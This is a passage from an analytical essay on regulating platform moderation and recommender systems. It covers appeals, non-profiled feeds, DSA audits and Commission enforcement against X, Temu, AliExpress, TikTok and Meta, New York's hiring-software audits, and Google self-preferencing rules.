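The legal scholar Evelyn Douek doubts that more appeals would fix content moderation. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), she argues that lawmakers wrongly picture moderation as a series of court cases, each about one post. Platforms make so many decisions that mistakes are inevitable, and the important choices come before any appeal, when platforms set thresholds, assign staff and decide which kinds of mistake to tolerate. Appeals also help only the people who complain. Douek wants regulators to focus on how platforms organise the work, for instance by requiring them to separate the staff who enforce the rules from those responsible for growth and lobbying, and to produce annual moderation plans.

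In the flooded village example from the section on sampling, software wrongly removed 5,000 posts as spam. If 6 percent of the posters appeal and all of them win, 300 posts return and 4,700 stay down. Reviewers who treat the 300 appeals as separate cases may never notice that one faulty filter caused them all. An engineer who found the filter could restore all the posts at once, including those of people who didn't know they could appeal.

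The usual reply is that a person is owed an answer however accurate the system is on average. If a platform wrongly closes a shop's account, it doesn't help the owner to learn that 99 percent of closures were correct. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling rests on the same idea. The court gave CK a right to understand why she was refused, without considering how accurate the agency's scores were overall.

The reply is convincing for accounts, loans and jobs, where a mistake can cost someone her income. It is weaker for a single deleted comment, and a platform that spends an hour of skilled work on each of those will have less time to find faulty filters. But Douek's argument doesn't justify abolishing appeals even for comments, because 300 complaints from one village in an afternoon are a very good sign that something has broken. The platform should have to act on them. When a reviewer reverses a decision,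 the software could search for others made by the same rule for the same reason. Staff could then check a sample and reverse the rest if the mistake is general.

Many platforms still handle the basics poorly. In KPMG's comparison of the platforms' audit reports for 2024/2025, auditors gave more negative opinions on content moderation duties than on any others, especially on how platforms handle internal complaints.

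### A feed without profiling

Users can't sensibly appeal the order of a feed that changes every time they open it. For rankings, the DSA instead gives them a choice: Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), a legal analysis of online advertising, argues that this requirement also applies to ad selection.

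A feed without profiling still needs a ranking rule. TikTok's version, introduced in 2023, replaced personal recommendations with videos popular in the user's area and worldwide, and showed posts from followed accounts in chronological order, according to Digital Watch's *TikTok adapts to EU regulations*. A popularity ranking can have its own biases, for instance against small creators or less widely spoken languages.

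Platforms earn more when people stay longer, so they have little reason to make a feed without profiling attractive. EDRi's *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026) objects that YouTube users can get such a feed only by switching off their watch history, which they also use to find videos they have already seen. YouTube's set-up screens don't mention that switching off watch history gives them this feed.

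Facebook and Instagram let users choose a feed without profiling, but switched them back to the profiled feed each time they reopened the app or moved to another section. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued, and in October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to remember the user's choice and make the option easy to find, as Fabbri (2026) recounts in *Ineffective by design*. The order covers only users in the Netherlands. Meta had argued that the changes would take six to twelve months, but it made them in about three. An appeal court upheld the order in March 2026 and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Meta has taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court.

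### Who switches and what changes

There seems to be no public figure for how many Europeans use these feeds. In August 2025, according to Fabbri, the Commission invited bids for research into, among other things, how often users switch. On X, where the chronological feed is a tab beside the main one, 24 percent of the Americans in Gauthier and colleagues' study were already using it. The share is probably lower where the option is several menus deep. The Dutch order created a natural experiment, because Meta could compare how many people switched in the Netherlands before and after January 2026, and with neighbouring countries that kept the old design.

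The evidence is better on what happens when researchers switch people's feeds for them. Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, moved randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but those on Facebook saw fewer uncivil posts. Their political attitudes did not change measurably. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) puts the fall in use and engagement at 20 to 50 percent across the most drastic experiments, which include this one and a study in which people left Facebook altogether.

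*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) found in an experiment that removing personalisation led the fifth of users who had seen the most toxic content to view 23 percent fewer posts. The fifth who had seen the least didn't cut back, although their feeds changed more than those of users in the middle. Some of the benefit may have been lost, because the heavily exposed users also reported spending more time on other platforms.

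These experiments assigned people to a feed, so they don't show what happens to people who choose one. Someone who looks for the setting may already want to use the app less.

### Letting someone else do the ranking

A choice between a platform's profiled feed and its plainer one is narrow. Under a proposal often called "middleware", independent services would rank the platform's posts, and each user would pick a service. A newspaper might offer a feed of well-sourced news, and a parents' group might offer one without gambling content.

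The social network Bluesky already works partly like this. When a user opens a feed that an outsider has built, Bluesky requests an ordered list of posts from the outsider's server, then fetches the posts itself and applies the user's blocks and moderation settings. The outsider controls the ranking without having to run a social network.

Larger platforms haven't opened their main feeds in this way, and Article 38 doesn't require it. The last section's experiments, which used extensions to re-rank Facebook, X and Reddit, show that outsiders can do this on a desktop browser without the platform's help. They also suggest that a worthy ranking may not be popular. Someone has to pay for the computing, and a service funded by advertising would have the same reason as the platform to keep people scrolling.

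The privacy problem is harder to solve. An outside ranking service has to see the posts it ranks, including those from a user's friends, who never agreed to share them with it. This is much less of a problem for public posts, which make up most of Bluesky, than for posts in a private Facebook group. A platform could instead run the outsider's ranking program on its own servers and let no data out, but then users would have to trust the platform to run it faithfully.

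Overseers would also have more systems to watch. If a hundred services ranked posts for a million people each, a fault in one would reach fewer people, but most of the services would be too small to fall under the DSA's heaviest duties.

Being able to choose a ranking mainly helps the people who read a feed. A baker whose videos have stopped reaching her customers can't fix that by changing her own settings, because her reach depends on the rankings that other people use. An Uber driver has even less choice, since he can't pick another company's software to send him Uber's passengers.

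## Auditing companies and enforcing the rules

People who can't fix a ranking themselves depend on someone who can make the platform examine and repair its software. For very large platforms in the EU, the Digital Services Act (DSA) divides that job among the platform, an auditor it hires, and the European Commission.

### A year under the Digital Services Act

A very large platform has to assess the systemic risks of its service, including the part its recommender system plays, at least once a year and before launching a feature that could seriously change those risks. It then has to reduce them with "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures. The platform chooses and pays an outside auditor, who rates the platform's compliance with each duty as positive, positive with comments or negative. The platform has a month to respond to the auditor's recommendations and must explain any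 that it won't carry out. It publishes the risk assessment, the audit and its response, minus confidential passages, within three months of receiving the audit.

This schedule makes the documents old by the time anyone can read them. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes the batch that platforms were publishing at the end of 2026. In that batch, TikTok reports labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated between April 2025 and March 2026. It is unclear what share of the platform's AI-generated videos this was.

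*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines how TikTok's 2025 assessment handled "rabbit holes", which are runs of increasingly similar recommendations, for instance about weight loss. TikTok accepted that such runs can harm people even if every video follows TikTok's rules. But it put them in a broad category with spending too long in the app and comparing oneself with others, and rated the category as a whole "medium-high" before safeguards and "medium" after them.

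The main safeguard is "dispersion", software that avoids recommending a series of similar videos on sensitive themes. To support the lower rating, TikTok cited the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion deals with videos that break no rules. Isola points out that the number of removals therefore doesn't indicate whether a user still gets a fifth video on the same theme. TikTok also didn't say how much repetition it tolerates.

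TikTok has had the means to collect better evidence. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the company kept about 10 percent of its users as a control group, without the changes meant to prevent repeated exposure. One of them, a 16-year-old American, took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Comparing this group with other users would show how far the changes reduced repetition. A company that leaves people unprotected to test a safeguard has little excuse for omitting the results from its risk assessment.

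### What the auditors test

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares 23 audits. Nineteen platforms received a negative overall opinion, but only about 6 percent of the ratings for individual duties were negative. The individual ratings are much more informative, because one negative rating is normally enough to make the overall opinion negative. If a platform had 50 duties, each with an independent 6 percent chance of a negative rating, it would receive a negative overall opinion about 95 percent of the time.

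According to KPMG, the auditor in X's 2025 audit gave the company no rating worse than "positive with comments" on any duty, including those on recommender systems. The overall opinion was still negative because the Commission had so many open investigations into X.

An auditor examining a recommender mainly checks whether the platform explains its main ranking criteria in plain language and offers a feed without profiling. The auditor can test controls, which means checking that the company has a suitable procedure and follows it, for example that someone reviews the published criteria whenever engineers change the ranking. The auditor can also use substantive tests, which check the result, for example by comparing the published criteria with the code, or by switching off profiling on an account and examining which data the feed still uses. KPMG found that every recommender audit used substantive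 tests, either alone or with tests of controls, because no platform's controls were good enough to rely on by themselves.

None of the 2025 audits gave a negative rating on the duties for recommender systems, whereas 13 to 25 percent of the ratings on these duties were negative a year earlier. Many platforms still said too little about how they weight their ranking criteria. A fully positive rating means only that the company describes its ranking and offers an alternative. Harm from the ranking falls under the duties on systemic risk, which auditors had more trouble assessing. On the duty to reduce risks, 7 of the 23 ratings were positive, 10 were positive with comments and 2 were negative. In the other 4 cases the auditor reached no conclusion.

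Auditors often declined to judge social networks' handling of systemic risks while the Commission was investigating them. Their caution is understandable, since the Commission might soon have contradicted a favourable opinion, but it leaves readers without an opinion on some of the services where they most need one. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion. Zalando's auditor left many duties unrated for the more ordinary reason that it lacked evidence.

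### Methods borrowed from accounting

In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) criticise the methods used in the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, published in 2024. The auditors followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than auditing financial statements. Under this standard, auditors inspect records, watch staff at work, question managers, ask third parties for confirmation and repeat procedures themselves. These methods work well for a payroll system, where a control that works now will usually keep working, but a recommender responds differently to each user, and its behaviour can change even when the procedures around it stay the same.

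Auditors can also end up judging a platform by its own inaccurate description of how it works. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok showed videos to accounts that had never posted a comment. TikTok explained 34 percent of those videos with "You commented on similar videos". An auditor who only checked that TikTok offers explanations would have passed it without noticing the error, which a test account would have revealed.

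The researchers want auditors to simulate users, as outside testers do. Auditors can do this better than outsiders because they can also ask for the platform's logs. Inspecting records is still useful, as long as nobody concludes too much from a small sample. If an auditor checks 25 randomly chosen changes to a ranking system and finds that all were properly approved, up to 11 percent of all the changes could still lack proper approval.

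The auditor's dependence on the platform for its fee is harder to fix. The DSA bars an auditor from selling the platform related services in the year before or after the audit, from charging a fee that depends on the result, and from auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row. But an auditor that wants to be hired again the next year still has an incentive to please the platform. Solarova and colleagues mention rotating auditors or using publicly funded ones, and either would weaken that incentive.

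### Pornhub and Stripchat

Paid auditors can still give a company a negative rating. In 2026 FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, according to Scott and Jahangir. Pornhub refuses to verify ages across its site, arguing that this would push people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy, but FTI rejected that argument. A negative audit carries no penalty of its own, so Pornhub could keep its policy despite both ratings.

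Stripchat, another pornography site, was the only service with a fully positive audit in KPMG's comparison. In the first half of 2026, the Commission preliminarily found Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos in breach, criticising their risk assessments and their practice of simply asking visitors whether they are adults (Sarah K, 2026, *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, a review for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate). These findings aren't final, and the audit and the Commission's case may cover different periods. If the Commission confirms the findings, though, Pornhub's critical auditor will look much more reliable than Stripchat's.

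### Fines and open cases

Only the Commission can turn such criticism into a penalty for a very large platform. After investigating, it sends preliminary findings, which are accusations that the company can answer after seeing the evidence. The case can end with binding commitments, much like a settlement, or with a decision that the company broke the law and a fine of up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, as Peers explains. The main cases had reached these stages by early December 2026:

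| Company | Issue | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| X | Paid checkmarks, ad archive, researchers' access to data | €120 million fine, December 2025; action plan accepted, July 2026 |
| Temu | Assessing the risk of illegal products | €200 million fine, May 2026 |
| Temu | Reducing that risk | Preliminary findings, November 2026 |
| AliExpress | Illegal, unsafe and counterfeit products | €550 million fine, July 2026 |
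| TikTok | Addictive design; minors' accounts; the For You feed | Preliminary findings, February, July and November 2026 |
| TikTok | Ad archive | Commitments accepted, December 2025 |
| Meta | Children under 13; addictive design; scam advertisements | Preliminary findings, 2026 |
| Meta | Reporting illegal content and contesting decisions | Commitments accepted, November 2026 |
| Meta and TikTok | Researchers' access to data | Preliminary findings, October 2025 |
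| Four pornography sites | Access by children | Preliminary findings, first half of 2026 |

The fine on X was the first under the DSA. *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) summarises the three breaches: X let people buy a checkmark that looked like proof of identity, kept an advertisement archive that lacked basic information such as who had paid, and obstructed researchers. X challenged the fine in the EU's General Court in February 2026. *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that the Commission approved X's plan to correct the violations on 15 July. The Commission is still investigating X's recommender system and its use of Grok.

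In Temu's case, the Commission arranged its own testing by having an independent organisation buy products from the site. A "very high percentage" of the chargers failed basic safety tests, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). Temu's risk assessment had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about Temu. Politis' *EU Fines Temu €200 Million Over Dangerous Products and Failed Safety Checks* reports that the company called the fine disproportionate and said it concerned an assessment from 2024, not its current systems. In November 2026 the Commission also preliminarily found that Temu's product checks, moderation and penalties for sellers don't work well enough, according to its *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*.

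AliExpress, a rival marketplace, received the largest of these fines, €550 million, for failing both to assess and to reduce the risk of illegal products. Some traders had got around its controls and listed counterfeits. The Commission considered the number of people affected and the length of the breach, but gave some weight to how new the DSA was, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU fines AliExpress €550 million over DSA breaches* (2026). The fine comes to about €2.75 for each of the company's nearly 200 million EU users. AliExpress had to submit an action plan by 20 October 2026, and told DW that it plans to appeal.

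The newest case concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The European Commission says in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, that millions of these ads have been viewed billions of times in the EU. Some use AI-generated images of public figures to promote fake investments. The Commission drew on outside evidence, complaints forwarded by regulators in Ireland, Czechia and Austria, and Meta's answers to its questions. It wants Meta to verify advertisers, make it easier to report scams in bulk and exchange warnings with banks.

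Meta had identified the risk itself, but the risk remained largely unchanged through the company's first four annual assessments. Repeated assessments can therefore fail to reduce a known problem by much. Meta now has a chance to reply.

### The case against TikTok's feed

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed or sufficiently reduced the rabbit-hole effect of its For You feed. Officials said it was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major social network's engagement-based ranking.

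According to Martin, investigators obtained internal documents and data from TikTok and analysed about 20,000 videos with psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips, because the alleged harm comes from repetition. They concluded that dispersion doesn't vary the feed enough, that refreshing it helps only briefly, and that pressing "not interested" stops working after a while. One official said the investigators hadn't needed the exact algorithm.

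The Commission keeps its detailed test methods secret so that platforms can't tune their software to pass. This is a sensible precaution, since Volkswagen's diesel cars met emissions limits in the laboratory by using software that detected the test. TikTok can examine the investigation file, but outsiders can't yet judge how strong the evidence is. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026).

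The Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time as a signal, rely more on what users say they want, make its controls easier to find and test the algorithm regularly, as Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) reports. A simplified score shows what dropping viewing time could do. Suppose a like counts 1 and watching to the end counts 0.5:

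| Video | Chance of a like | Chance of watching to the end | Score with viewing time | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight loss | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Cooking | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

Suppose a viewer can't look away from a weight-loss video but rarely presses "like" on such videos. A feed that counts viewing time ranks that video above a cooking video, and dropping viewing time reverses the order. But dropping it doesn't help someone who also presses "like" on weight-loss videos, perhaps out of sympathy with the people in them. It could also make the feed worse for the many people who watch contentedly and never press anything.

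The Commission would therefore do better to judge TikTok by what its feed shows people than by whether it removed one signal. It could require TikTok to report how many of the next 100 videos cover the same theme after someone lingers on a video about a sensitive topic, and to compare this with a version of the feed with stronger safeguards. This would require a limit on repetition, which TikTok hasn't published. The Commission also didn't explain in its announcement what the regular tests should look like.

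### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires a narrower kind of audit. It bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has examined them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

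The audit centers on the "impact ratio", which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If a tool selects 200 of 1,000 men (20 percent) and 120 of 800 women (15 percent), the women's impact ratio is 15/20, or 0.75. The auditor calculates ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. A ratio below 0.8 is a traditional warning sign in US employment law, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer may publish a ratio of 0.4 and still comply with that law, although other discrimination laws apply. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks people who would do the job well.

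The rules cover a tool only if it largely determines the decision, for example because the employer gives its score more weight than any other criterion. Employers decide for themselves whether a tool meets this test. In a study published in 2024, researchers from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and Data & Society checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. They couldn't tell whether the other employers were breaking the law, had decided that it didn't cover their tools, or didn't use any.

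In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli's office reviewed how New York City enforced its rules on hiring software. The responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. When the auditors called the city's helpline about hiring software, three quarters of their calls never reached the department. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

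Penalties run up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day counts separately, so a year of using an unaudited tool could cost an employer over $500,000. But employers have little to fear if nobody checks for violations. Waiting for complaints works much better for a law on noisy bars than for one on hiring software, because a rejected applicant often can't tell that software was involved. City staff could easily adapt the Commission's practice of buying suspicious chargers by applying for jobs and checking what notice they get.

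### Google's own services

The EU's Digital Markets Act, which is separate from the DSA, bans designated "gatekeepers" from ranking their own products and services more favourably than similar ones from competitors. The ban regulates the ranking itself and does not rely on an audit. It has applied to Google since March 2024.

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion under ordinary competition law for placing its own shopping comparison service prominently in search results while demoting rivals. The Commission had analysed about 1.7 billion search queries. Even the highest-ranked rival appeared on average only on the fourth page, although the first page receives about 95 percent of clicks. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the fine in September 2024, nearly 14 years after the investigation began.

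Google responded to the 2017 decision by letting rival services bid for places in its shopping box. Its own shopping service had to bid too, so the treatment was formally equal, but rivals paid Google while the shopping service's payments stayed within the company.

Under the newer law, the Commission does not have to prove that Google dominates the market or show the effect on competition. In March 2025, a year after the ban took effect, the Commission preliminarily found that Google still favoured its own shopping, hotel, transport, financial and sports results by placing them at the top or in special boxes with better graphics. A regulator has to check the whole page, because a rule that covered only the order of the blue links would miss Google's own box above them. The airline rules had a similar weakness when they covered only the main screen.

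Google objects that the ban helps large comparison sites at the expense of the businesses they list. In 2024 it said that its changes to comply had cut free clicks to hotels' own booking pages by up to 30 percent. Google has a stake in the outcome, but the concern is reasonable. A hotel may owe a commission whether a search leads to Booking.com or to Google's hotel box. A regulator should consider the effects on hotels and travellers as well as on Google's rivals.

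### Objections to the Digital Services Act

Cost is the most straightforward complaint. Platforms pay for their audits, their compliance staff and a fee that funds the Commission's supervision. Meta said in 2023 that more than 1,000 people were working on the DSA. Defenders reply that the heaviest duties apply only to very large platforms, and that the fee can't exceed 0.05 percent of a company's worldwide net income. This is a good answer for Meta but a weaker one for Wikipedia, which has to meet the same duties while relying on donations and volunteers. Wikipedia had the highest share of negative ratings in KPMG's comparison, partly because its auditor rated whole articles of the law and KPMG counted each rating once for every duty in the article.

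Critics also fear for free speech. "Systemic risk" includes vague harms such as negative effects on civic discourse, and platforms may remove lawful posts to avoid fines. Defenders of the law usually reply that it also treats damage to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression, as a systemic risk, and that it lets users appeal. The fines so far support this reply, since X's concerned checkmarks, advertising records and research data, and the others concerned products. In the TikTok case, officials stressed that they weren't asking for removals. But showing a video to fewer people also limits its author's reach. If TikTok's software can't tell a woman's videos about recovering from an eating disorder from videos that encourage one, she could lose the viewers who would benefit most.

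The US government objects that the DSA censors Americans and singles out American companies. In December 2025 it imposed visa bans on five Europeans, including the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton and the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Peers points out that nearly half of the companies with designated services aren't American. Of the €870 million in fines on X, Temu and AliExpress, the two Chinese marketplaces owe €750 million. These figures are good evidence that the DSA doesn't single out American companies, but they don't show whether it censors Americans, which depends on what the Commission makes platforms do.

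Others complain that the audits only certify paperwork, and much of the evidence on recommenders supports them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, says that risk assessments "are not box-ticking exercises", and the Commission has used poor ones as evidence against Temu and, provisionally, Meta. According to Sarah K, it described Meta's assessment of the risks to under-13s as "incomplete and arbitrary". Using poor assessments as evidence gives companies a reason to do them properly, but it may also tempt their lawyers to write as vaguely as possible, because investigators can use any problem a company admits. The Commission can counter this by punishing vagueness, as it did with Temu.

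The objection that enforcement is too slow is the hardest to answer. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023, and X has until January 2027 to finish its repairs. The Commission opened its TikTok case in February 2024 and took 32 months to produce findings on the feed. A platform that released a new ranking algorithm every four weeks, as Elon Musk promised for X, would release about 35 versions in those 32 months.

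The Commission has faster tools. It accepted TikTok's commitments on advertising records seven months after its preliminary findings. It can also order interim measures during an investigation if users risk serious harm, but it hasn't used them for TikTok's feed, as Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie notes. The law's defenders can fairly say that careful cases are more likely to survive in court, and that a duty to keep testing would apply to every later version. But neither benefit protects a 13-year-old who is in a rabbit hole today, so the Commission ought to explain why it hasn't used interim measures.

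### How to judge an audit

A reader with a few hundred pages of audit in front of her can start with five checks:

| Check | What a good audit contains | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A rating for each duty, with the dates and versions of the software examined | An overall opinion, or silence on whatever a regulator is investigating |
| Access | Code, logs and experiment results that the auditor selected | Interviews, screenshots and samples that the company selected |
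| Independence | The fee, the auditor's other work for the company and the number of years it has held the job | A bare statement that the auditor is independent |
| Tests run | Tests of what users actually get, with sample sizes and failures | Proof only that a policy exists |
| Follow-up | A deadline for each repair and a repeat of the test that failed | The same finding two years running |

Anyone reading the audit should also read the company's responses from this year and last year. If the company promised a repair last year, this year's auditor should have tested it.
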